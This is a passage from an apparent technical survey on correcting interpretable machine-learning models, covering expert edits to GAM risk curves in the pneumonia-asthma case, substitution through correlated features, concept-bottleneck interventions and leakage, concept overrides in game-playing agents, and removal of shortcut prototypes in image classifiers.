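A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k).

In a model of the risk of death, g(y) is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the patient dies. β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into risk points. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear one. An expert who redraws the age curve changes each patient's log odds by the change in the curve's height at that patient's age.

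Many GAMs also include terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps. These terms complicate editing. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a documentation page for software that fits GAMs, warns that forcing one feature's curve to rise or fall throughout does not change any pair terms that include that feature.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system that learned readable rules found that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data.

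Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent home people who badly needed care.

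The researchers knew how to remove the asthma effect from the neural networks, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, for example from pregnant patients, who might also have received more aggressive treatment. They therefore used logistic regression, a linear model in which people could change the asthma weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on records of 14,199 of these patients. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The researchers proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

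The model was right about who died given the care they received, but doctors needed to know who would die without hospital care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. The fault is therefore closer to a misspecified reward than to goal misgeneralization. Measuring asthmatic patients' risk without hospital care would require sending them home to see how many died, which Caruana (2017) points out would be unethical, so the case for the edit has to rest on medical knowledge.

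### What the clinicians changed

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that lets people redraw a GAM's curves in a web browser. In its example, a hypothetical doctor deletes the asthma effect, which raises its score from −0.2 to 0. For an asthmatic patient whose other features imply the dataset's average risk of 10.9%, the edit raises the prediction from about 9.1% to 10.9%. That may still be too low if the patient stays at home.

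In *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), two physicians on the team helped edit real models. One physician edited a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis. A researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussing the changes with a physician. The table shows some of their edits.

| Model and feature | What the model had learned | Edit | Reason |
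|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, temperature | Risk dips between 103 and 104°F | Flatten the dip | Doctors may have delayed treatment to see whether fever-reducing drugs worked |
| Sepsis, breathing rate | Risk falls when breathing is very slow | Keep the risk level | The fall has no physiological explanation |
| Sepsis, blood pressure | Risk falls at the lowest readings | Raise the risk there | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
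| Pneumonia, age | Risk drops sharply after 100 | Use the risk of slightly younger patients | Very old patients might miss care |
| Pneumonia, age | Risk jumps between 86 and 87 | Draw a straight line from 81 to 87 | Patients just below the jump might miss care |
| Pneumonia, asthma | Asthma lowers the risk | Delete the effect | Asthmatic patients might miss care |

Some of these edits reflect values as much as medical facts. The lowest blood-pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician still preferred to treat them as high risk. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm than missed cases.

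The tool recalculates a model's accuracy after each edit. When the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004, or two more errors, both false alarms. The tool also showed that the edit affected 28 people in the sample, disproportionately women.

These figures help an editor notice side effects, but they can't show whether the edit was right. The sample came from the model's own training data, so it contains the pattern the physicians distrusted. Even correctly removing the asthma effect should make the model fit these records slightly worse.

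In the formal evaluation, seven data scientists each spent about an hour editing a model of loan repayment, then rated the tool out of 7. Their ratings averaged 6.14 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. Nobody retrained an edited model, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there.

The participants also disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense because such people may have little borrowing experience. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another left the scores unchanged.

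Some participants already corrected models at work by leaving out features. One removed features whose curves looked wrong to domain experts, and another's compliance team decided which features to include. Refitting a model without a feature can have quite a different effect from deleting that feature's curve.

### A worked example of substitution

Suppose a linear model gives a patient with neither asthma nor wheezing a 10% risk of death. A history of asthma subtracts 5 percentage points, which is the unwanted effect, and wheezing adds 3, which is harmless. Half of the wheezing patients have asthma, compared with a tenth of the others. (These numbers are invented, and the model predicts risk directly instead of log odds to keep the arithmetic simple.)

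If an expert set the asthma weight to zero in the trained model, wheezing would keep its weight of 3, so the model would predict 13% for every wheezing patient and 10% for everyone else.

Alternatively, the expert could delete asthma from the data and refit the model. With only one yes-or-no feature left, the best fit is the average risk in each group:

- wheezing: 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 8 = 10.5%
- not wheezing: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5%

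The weight on wheezing has fallen from 3 to 1. In general,

refitted weight = harmless weight + unwanted weight × d,

where d is the share of people with the unwanted feature among those who have the harmless one, minus the share among those who don't. Here d is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so 40% of the asthma effect has returned through wheezing. This is substitution, which statisticians study as omitted-variable bias and which can also happen among the example patches, or prototypes, that some image classifiers use.

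| Model | Weight on asthma | Weight on wheezing |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | −5 | 3 |
| Asthma weight set to zero | 0 | 3 |
| Asthma dropped, model refitted | None | 1 |

Refitting also harms patients whose risk the original model estimated well. The predicted risk for someone who wheezes but has no asthma fell from 13% to 10.5%, although this person never benefited from the extra care that asthmatic patients received.

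The refitted model still fits the records better than the edited one, because refitting finds the best weights for the features that remain after asthma is removed. Anyone who chooses between the two by accuracy on similar data will tend to choose the refitted model, which contains the substitution.

Freezing an edit during further training protects the edited weight but not the rest of the model. By the same arithmetic, if the expert freezes the asthma weight at zero and trains the other weights to convergence on the same records, the weight on wheezing falls to 1, as it would if the data had no asthma variable. If the asthma weight stays trainable, it returns to −5.

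### The case for editing afterwards

In his slides, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect features in the model ("Let model become as biased as it can be") and then delete or edit the terms that look wrong. The slides report no experiment comparing this with dropping the features first. Part of the reasoning is in the 2015 paper, where Caruana and colleagues note that removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of correlated features.

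InterpretML's *What the FAQ* similarly recommends waiting until after training to force a curve to rise or fall throughout, because a model trained under that constraint can compensate through highly correlated features. The FAQ describes this compensation as an observation but reports no measurements.

In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018) present a method with both proofs and experiments. They train a full model, which includes a sensitive feature such as sex, then give everyone the same value for that feature and adjust the cut-off for a positive decision. They define latent discrimination as a classifier reversing the full model's ranking of two people in the same group. They prove that their method avoids this if the full model combines the sensitive feature with a single score computed from all the other features, and a higher score always moves the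 prediction in the same direction. A GAM meets this condition if it has no pair terms that include the sensitive feature.

On data about income, credit and reoffending, their linear classifiers had less latent discrimination than classifiers trained without the sensitive feature. That is almost guaranteed, because their definition uses the full model's ranking as the standard. A more informative result is that the gap between groups in positive decision rates was also smaller, with little loss of accuracy. They also report good results for neural networks, which their proofs do not cover.

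Substitution appears to matter in practice too. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied algorithms that predict risk for defendants awaiting trial in New York City. The commonly used algorithms exclude race, but nearly all include features correlated with it. Two statistical corrections for race's indirect effects through these features substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had proposed a way to remove such effects without banning every correlated variable.

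*BAdd* (2024) applies a related idea to neural networks. It supplies the protected attribute during training, so that the network has less need to encode it in its other features. It then retrains the final layer without the attribute. This retraining is a refit, so the method depends on the rest of the network having learned little about the attribute.

### When the unwanted effect is not in its own curve

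Editing a trained model removes an unwanted effect only if the effect appears where the expert will look for it. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of training a GAM to predict reoffending. One cycled through the features in turn, and the other improved the most informative feature at each step. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the first showed a much larger effect of race. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second had absorbed this effect into stronger, correlated features. Deleting the second model's nearly flat race curve would change its predictions very little.

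This affects how people should train a model they plan to edit. Since February 2024, InterpretML has mixed both ways of choosing features by default, which may change the curves, according to its documentation. Developers can switch back to taking features in turn, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest doing so before looking for unwanted effects, although they did not test the mixture.

Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because of the care they received, and the model has no feature for that care. The asthma term therefore acts as a substitute for it, and the terms that assign low risk to chronic lung disease and chest pain may also be substitutes for missing features. Deleting the asthma term leaves those others in place, so the expert has to find each one. That is feasible with the pneumonia model's 56 terms, but Caruana and colleagues also trained a hospital readmission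 model with more than 4,000, which they admit is too many to examine carefully.

Training on every available feature can also make a bad target harder to notice. In research reported by Stanford HAI, Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues argue that many risk models have too much data rather than too little and may not predict what they are supposed to. If the recorded outcome is misleading, extra features can help a model reproduce it more closely. Caruana's advice relies on an expert to find and remove the effects.

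### What carries over to agents

The pneumonia model has no reward to maximize and takes no actions. The asthma edit corrects for how hospitals treated the patients in the data, so it is not direct evidence that an edit can change an agent's learned objective.

The records also stay the same whatever the model predicts, whereas an agent's policy affects what it experiences next. An edited Seaquest agent surfaces more often, so it collects different training data. The correlations in the data can change with the policy, so nobody could calculate the amount of substitution from the old data alone.

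Substitution should still occur in agents, because an agent that keeps training while a rule is frozen can also shift to correlated inputs. Whether that shift is harmful depends on what the removed input contributed.

The Pong agents that trained without the opponent correspond to the refitted model here. Their best substitute for the opponent's height was the ball's height, which they should have used all along. Caruana's advice might have worked worse for Pong, because the two heights were so closely correlated that training could have put nearly all the weight on the opponent's. Deleting that weight afterwards would then have left an agent that barely responded to the ball.

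## Correcting concepts at decision time in concept bottleneck models

A doctor who redraws part of a curve in a risk model changes the prediction for every patient in that range. Concept bottleneck models also allow corrections for a single patient. If such a model wrongly detects a bone spur on an X-ray, a radiologist can overwrite that concept, and the model makes a new prediction from the corrected set of concepts.

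### Overwriting a concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this procedure in models with two parts. The first, g, predicts the concepts ĉ = g(x) from an image x. The second, f, predicts the answer ŷ = f(ĉ) from the concepts alone. To correct concept j, an expert replaces ĉⱼ with its true value cⱼ, and f runs again. Neither g nor f changes.

The first task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A program stood in for the expert and looked up the true values, which mostly came from a single radiologist. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The second task was to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Corrections helped there too, but the program chose which groups of related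 attributes to correct at random, and had to correct several groups to make a large difference.

How the researchers trained the two parts affected how well corrections worked. On the bird task, the error rate before any corrections was 24.0% for a model whose f had learned from true concept values and 19.9% for a model whose two parts had learned together. But corrections helped the first model more, because its f had learned from the kind of values that an expert enters. In the knee task, the researchers also trained the two parts together with very little weight on concept accuracy. Correcting that model's concepts made its grades slightly less accurate.

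### Which corrections help

Experts' time is expensive, so the order in which they correct concepts matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing that order. Halving the error on the bird images took 43 corrections per image in random order, but 12 when the expert started with the most uncertain predictions, those with probabilities closest to 0.5.

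On photographs of skin disease, however, corrections raised the average error under three of the four training methods. Even with every concept corrected, the error was still around 29%, compared with 0% on the bird dataset. A likely reason is that the list of skin concepts leaves out things that matter for the diagnosis. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, an error of about 13% remained after all the corrections, compared with zero when none were hidden.

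Experts can also enter wrong values. If a bird's wings are out of view, researchers commonly set all the wing attributes to zero. A black tern's wings are still black when hidden, but the zero records them as not black. When Shin and colleagues applied this practice to images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

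The perfect score on the birds partly results from how researchers prepare the data. They label every image of a species with the attributes that most images of that species have. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. An expert who correctly enters "white" for a tern with white underparts can therefore cause the model to name the wrong species.

### Reusing a correction

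Koh and colleagues' procedure discards each correction after one use, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar image. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores each correction with the network's internal encoding of the image. For a new image, the system finds the closest stored encoding and applies its correction only if the distance between the two encodings is below a threshold.

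The researchers compared this with fine-tuning (training the network further) on the same data. The table shows how often each version gave the right answer. In both digit tasks, the concept is which digit the image shows, and the answer is whether that digit is odd or even.

| Test images | Original model | With stored corrections | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
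| Digits, one of them rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the bird images that the memory matched to a stored correction. This was a fairly easy test, because the new images were blurred, recoloured or otherwise distorted copies of the photographs that the stored corrections came from.

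The coloured digits are the most relevant case for shortcuts because the network had learned to rely on colour, which correlated with the digit in training but not in the test. Stored corrections fixed some of the resulting mistakes, and fine-tuning fixed many more. But the fine-tuning data included images in which colour did not reliably indicate the digit, so much of the improvement probably came from the new data, as with the CoinRun agents trained on scattered coins.

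Users can also inspect a memory, and they can delete a correction that turns out to be wrong, which is difficult after fine-tuning. But a memory leaves the network unchanged, like the rules that Tappler and colleagues enforced in Pac-Man, so the old mistakes return if the memory is removed. Further training could also weaken it, because the encodings of new images would shift while the stored ones stayed the same.

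*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the model itself, so an edit applies to every future case. The method can correct concept labels in the training data, remove a whole concept, or add and remove training examples. It estimates how retraining would have changed the network's parameters, without retraining it. However, an accurate estimate should also reproduce any substitution that retraining would have caused, such as the shift from asthma to wheezing in the earlier example.

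### What a concept's value can carry

Koh and colleagues' joint model got worse after corrections because its concept values did not mean exactly what their names suggested. Most concept bottlenecks use soft values, such as a 0.7 probability that a bird has black wings. These values can also carry information about the answer or about other concepts, which researchers call leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones from these two predictions alone. The true concept values were always "no", so they could support only random guessing, with 50% accuracy, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

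This happened even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced. A soft value depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the value also helps identify which digit the image shows.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. When those two disagree, which happens half the time, the answer depends entirely on the third. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. It was 0.875 with the true values of the two labeled concepts, the highest those values allow, but 0.999 with soft predictions of the same concepts, so the predictions must also have contained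 information about the third.

An expert who overwrites 0.7 with 1 in such a model corrects the named concept but also erases whatever else the 0.7 conveyed. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade value. A doctor who corrects the grade could then erase those signs and change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

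Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A predicted concept Ĉ leaks information about the answer Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the concept's true value. They turned this into a score, along with a second one for leakage between concepts, and report that the two scores strongly predict how models differ in their response to corrections.

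*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed these scores for four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no evidence that correcting a concept will change the answer.

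Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 reduces how much information can leak, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Leakage can still occur, as Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image.

### Side channels

Some designers deliberately give f extra information through a side channel, a set of unlabelled values that bypasses the concepts. This can greatly improve accuracy. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports 47.6% accuracy for a model without leakage and 73.3% for one with 500 unlabelled values beside the concepts.

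Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel prevents clean corrections, because it may carry its own version of the concept the expert is correcting. In the extreme case, it carries the whole answer, and f can ignore the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a model that still responded to corrections when its side channel had 20 dimensions. With 500 dimensions, the concept predictions were about as good, but correcting more concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy.

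*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this dependence by replacing the side channel with a value that does not depend on the image and counting how many predictions stay the same. It found that leading models relied heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy, and that penalising this reliance made the models respond better to corrections. Entering deliberately wrong values is another useful check, because a model that bypasses its concepts should gain less from correct values and lose less from incorrect ones (*Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, 2025).

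Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless if training prepares the model for corrections. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalizes errors the model makes when all its concepts are set to their true values. With this term, the bird model with 500 unlabelled values responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the top five of the model without leakage. This is close to the overlap of 4.5 between two leak-free models trained from different random seeds. Without the extra term, the overlap with the leak-free model was only 2.0.

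*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this remedy is incomplete. An example with invented numbers shows why a true value can do harm. Suppose the right score for an image is 1, and f adds the concept's value to the side channel's. If g usually gives 0.6 on such images, the side channel can learn to supply the missing 0.4. An expert who replaces 0.6 with the true value of 1 then gets a score of 1.4.

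Training on fully corrected concepts prepares f for that situation, but an expert will rarely check every concept, and a partly corrected list mixes true values with the model's errors. Verghese and colleagues tested such mixtures on the birds with 80 sets of 50 concepts, correcting each set in 512 random orders. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the loss was at some point higher than before any corrections.

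The researchers then added a penalty for each correction that raises the loss. This reduced the share of sequences with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average peak in harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was common but small on average, though an average can hide larger harm to a few images. The harm was greater when the concept set left more of the answer unexplained, so experts should take more care when their list of concepts is less complete.

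### Overriding concepts in agents

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tested concepts in agents that play Go on a seven-by-seven board. The method sorts board positions into 64 clusters according to a trained network's internal features, then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current position's cluster. These clusters are the concepts, but they have no names, so a person cannot tell which one would be correct in a given position.

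Pravetz replaced the concept in each of 500 positions with each of five alternatives in turn. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions. This confirms that the concepts drive the agent's moves, but the result was nearly guaranteed because the policy receives no other information about the position. Replacing a concept could leave the move unchanged only if the old and new concepts led to the same move.

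The second experiment disabled one concept at a time by playing a random legal move whenever that concept was active. Disabling concept C16, which was active in 15.4% of positions, reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Disabling the most common concept, C47, which was active in 33.0% of positions, reduced it only to 90.6%. So how often a concept is active is a poor guide to how much it matters. The paper also states that disabling three other concepts raised the win rate, but this is impossible from a baseline of 100%, so the claim needs checking.

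These results show where good moves matter, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. Even winning is weak evidence of strategy here, because another of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games while treating every position as the same concept. The method also failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the new policy scored no better than random play. The clusters came from still frames, which don't show which way the ball is moving.

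In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a team of agents won every simulated battle until the researchers fixed one of its concepts at 0 or 1. The table shows how many of ten battles the team won in each setting.

| Concept | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C9 | None | 3 |
| C11 | None | 6 |
| C14 | 1 | 7 |

Either value made the team worse, probably because a fixed value is wrong for part of any battle. With so few battles, the smallest drop could be due to chance, but most of the others are too large to be.

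*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to Koh and colleagues' procedure. The researchers deliberately undertrained their agents, then corrected a random subset of each agent's concepts during play. After correction, agents whose concepts were chosen for relevance to decisions earned more reward than agents whose concepts were chosen in other ways. The advantage was 87% in a grid world and 40% in a pole-balancing task, but only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

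Other agents use concepts to predict what will happen next. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), switching off the concept "moka pot" and switching on "pan" made the moka pots fade from the predicted scene and a pan appear. This shows that the concepts influence the agent's predictions, but not that they influence its actions.

### Correct concepts and a wrong goal

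If correcting a concept changes an agent's action, that proves the concept influences the action, but not that the agent's objective has changed. The correction only improves the agent's information about the current situation, and an agent with perfectly accurate information can still pursue the wrong goal.

An interpretable CoinRun agent might have concepts for the positions of the coin and the end wall. If someone moved the coin, the agent might locate both correctly and still run to the wall, so an expert would find no incorrect concept values to fix. The expert could make it fetch the coin only by entering a false value, such as the coin's position in place of the wall's. The agent would then pass the test with the moved coin, but it would still be heading for wherever its inputs placed the wall, and it would run past the coin again as soon as the expert stopped intervening.

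False values are still useful for diagnosis. If changing the wall's recorded position alters the agent's route and changing the coin's does not, the agent is probably relying on the wall. This provides a separating test without building new levels. A lack of response is harder to interpret, because information about the coin could also reach the policy through leakage or a side channel. The altered values may also form a combination that was absent from training, in which case the agent's reaction may only reflect the unfamiliar input.

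Correcting concepts at decision time does not change the policy, so later training has nothing to undo. Developers could also train on the corrections, but this would mainly teach the concept predictor g to recognise concepts more accurately. The CoinRun agent would get better at locating the coin without learning to go to it. Making it pursue the coin would require changing the decision rules, the reward or the training levels, or permanently removing a misleading input, as in Pong.

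## Deleting misleading prototypes from image classifiers

A prototype network learns its concepts during training, unlike a concept bottleneck model, whose concepts people choose before training. The network compares parts of an image with learned image parts, called prototypes, and a person can look at each prototype and judge whether it should count. A bird classifier might have learned an albatross's beak, which is a sensible prototype, or a patch of sea, which is a shortcut.

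If someone deletes the sea prototype and training continues, another prototype may come to match the sea, which restores the same shortcut. The network may instead start to rely on the sky, which is a different shortcut. An edit that prevents one of these outcomes may not prevent the other.

### How a prototype network decides

The best-known design, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019. A neural network divides the image into a coarse grid and turns each region into a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each region, and converts it into an activation:

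log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. The activation is high for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. Only the best-matching region counts, so it doesn't matter where in the image the beak appears.

Each prototype belongs to one class, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of prototype activations. Training pulls prototypes towards regions in images of their own class and pushes them away from regions in images of other classes. It also regularly replaces each prototype with the closest region from a training image, which gives people a picture to inspect.

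Since the scores depend only on the activations, a shortcut can affect the answer only if some prototype responds to it. People can therefore try to correct the network by switching off prototypes. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) reports doing this in a study of fracture detection and skin cancer diagnosis, where the prototypes also made problems such as stray text in X-rays easy to spot. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* applies the idea to concept bottlenecks by tying each named concept to image parts, so people can check what the name stands for in the model.

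### Why a deletion may not last

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) explains why switching off a prototype is fragile. If the other prototypes continue to train, one of them can learn the same shortcut, because the training images still contain it. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this in Pong by removing the opponent from the inputs. Deleting a prototype is more like removing the distance between the two paddles while leaving both positions in the inputs.

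Freezing the other prototypes and refitting only their weights prevents this, but those prototypes may be of little use. Once a network can classify its training images correctly using a shortcut, better prototypes would barely reduce its training loss. In one network, both prototypes for a bird species matched a coloured square that the researchers had added to that species' photographs. When they trained a network with an extra loss term that pushed the two prototypes apart, one matched the square and the other matched nothing useful.

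### Forbidding whatever looks like the shortcut

Their own method, ProtoPDebug, forbids what a bad prototype shows instead of deleting the prototype. For each prototype, a person looks at the training images that activate it most strongly. If the highlighted area looks misleading, the program cuts it out and adds its encoding to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all of them. The network then trains further with an additional term, the forgetting loss:

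forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest activation between any prototype of the class and any patch forbidden for it.

This edit adds a penalty, so in principle training could keep the shortcut despite the penalty, but in practice the penalty was enormous. The researchers set ε to 10⁻⁸, which gives an exact match an activation of 18.4, and multiplied the forgetting loss by 100. In a network with five classes, a single prototype that exactly matched a forbidden patch would add about 370 to the training loss, whereas guessing at random among the five classes gives a loss of only 1.6. Even at a squared distance of 1 from the patch, the prototype would add about 14.

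The penalty is therefore close to a hard edit for anything that closely resembles the forbidden patch, but it weakens as the resemblance decreases and does nothing about a shortcut that looks different. An optional remembering loss rewards prototypes for matching patches that the person marked as good.

### Coloured squares, birds and X-rays

The first test used photographs of five bird species. For three of the species, the researchers put a coloured square at a random place in every training photograph, with a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. An ordinary prototype network learned the squares and did much worse on the test than one trained on clean photographs. ProtoPDebug needed only one example of each square to match the network trained on clean photographs.

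In an older method, IAIA-BL, people mark the irrelevant pixels in individual images. With three marked images it did no better than the ordinary network, and even with every training image marked it did worse than ProtoPDebug. A forbidden patch applies wherever it appears, rather than to a single photograph as a pixel mask does.

ProtoPDebug received its list of forbidden patches at the start of training, so this test measures whether it can prevent a shortcut rather than remove one. The network also sometimes learned to match water, a natural shortcut that was not on the list.

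The next experiment did start from networks that had already learned shortcuts. Bontempelli and colleagues chose the 20 bird species for which the background mattered most and corrected the five worst. In each round, ten people without special training judged whether highlighted patches covered part of the bird or only the background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time. The program blocked a patch if at least 80% of them said it was background.

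In the first round, 19 of the 97 patches showed only background, such as branches or sky. The count fell to 6 of 74 after the first correction and 3 of 78 after the second. Most of the forbidden shortcuts did not return, but new ones appeared, including the sea for one species. In an earlier version of the paper, Bontempelli and colleagues describe a run in which a chain replaced tree branches as the shortcut. The affected species, apparently the cliff swallow, was the only one of the five that the finished network recognised less well than before.

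Both runs ended after two corrections, when every prototype had passed inspection. A prototype passed if the image that activated it most showed no background patch, which is why three background patches could remain.

The researchers measured the result with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most images of a class and seldom gives other images the same label. They had swapped the backgrounds of the test photographs between species, which makes this a good test of whether a model recognises the bird or relies on the background. Average F1 for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69 in the published version, and the share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. For the seaside sparrow, however, the share rose from 0.79 to 0.95 but F1 only from 0.51 to 0.52, which suggests that a network can rely less on the background without getting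 much better at recognising the bird.

The last experiment was on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images came from two collections and the test images from two others, so marks left by one collection's equipment or labelling were unlikely to help on the test. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and forbade only obvious mistakes, such as prototypes that matched an elbow or the area outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over three rounds of correction.

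That is a large gain from a very low base. If this F1 is an average over the two classes, as in the coloured-square test, calling every test X-ray positive would score about 0.26. The unedited network predicted COVID too often, so it may have been hardly better than that. Calling every X-ray negative would score 0.40, which is also what the corrected network scored when trained without the remembering loss. The final model did better than both of these baselines, but was still far from useful in a hospital.

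### Choosing among equally good models

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining the prototypes. Their method, Proto-RSet, relies on the fact that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose training loss is below a chosen limit. (The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.)

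Nobody can compute this set for a whole neural network, so Proto-RSet freezes everything except the final weights on the prototypes. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves one weight per prototype. Let w be the list of weights and w* the list with the lowest loss. Near w*, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep this below the limit form an ellipsoid around w*. In most of the experiments, the limit was 10% above the lowest loss.

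Models that do not use prototype j have wⱼ = 0, so they all lie on a plane. The acceptable ones lie where this plane cuts through the ellipsoid. This intersection is a smaller ellipsoid, so a user can remove another prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable model uses prototype j.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the other weights. Suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 5, the lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55. If the weights change by x and y, the loss rises by

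0.005(x² + 1.6xy + y²).

The middle term, 1.6xy, reflects that the prototypes tend to respond to the same images, so one can make up for the other. Removing the first prototype means setting x to −5. If the second weight stays at 5, the loss is 0.625, which is over the limit, but raising that weight to 9 reduces the loss to 0.545. If the prototypes overlapped less, with a middle term of 1.0xy, the loss could not get below 0.59, and the program would report that the first prototype can't be removed.

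Real models behave similarly. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird classifiers, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight on prototype 415, although the two looked fairly different. In another example, removing one prototype for the least auklet raised the weight on a second from 5.0 to 9.0. Part of the asthma effect shifted to wheezing in the same way in the medical example. Here, at least, a user can look at the prototype that gained weight and remove it too.

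The researchers also removed up to 100 random prototypes from models that classify birds, dogs and cars, and compared several removal methods. One method set the unwanted weights to zero and then retrained the final layer with a penalty on those weights. The results showed a weakness of penalty edits, because the supposedly removed prototypes regained some weight, and the total weight regained grew as the researchers tried to remove more prototypes.

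Another method, which removed the prototypes outright and refitted the remaining weights, also kept its accuracy. Proto-RSet's main advantages over it are therefore its speed and its warning when a removal would reduce accuracy too much. Removing random prototypes is also an easy test, because misleading prototypes are often strongly supported by the training data, and removing those should reduce accuracy more.

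### What users removed and what it changed

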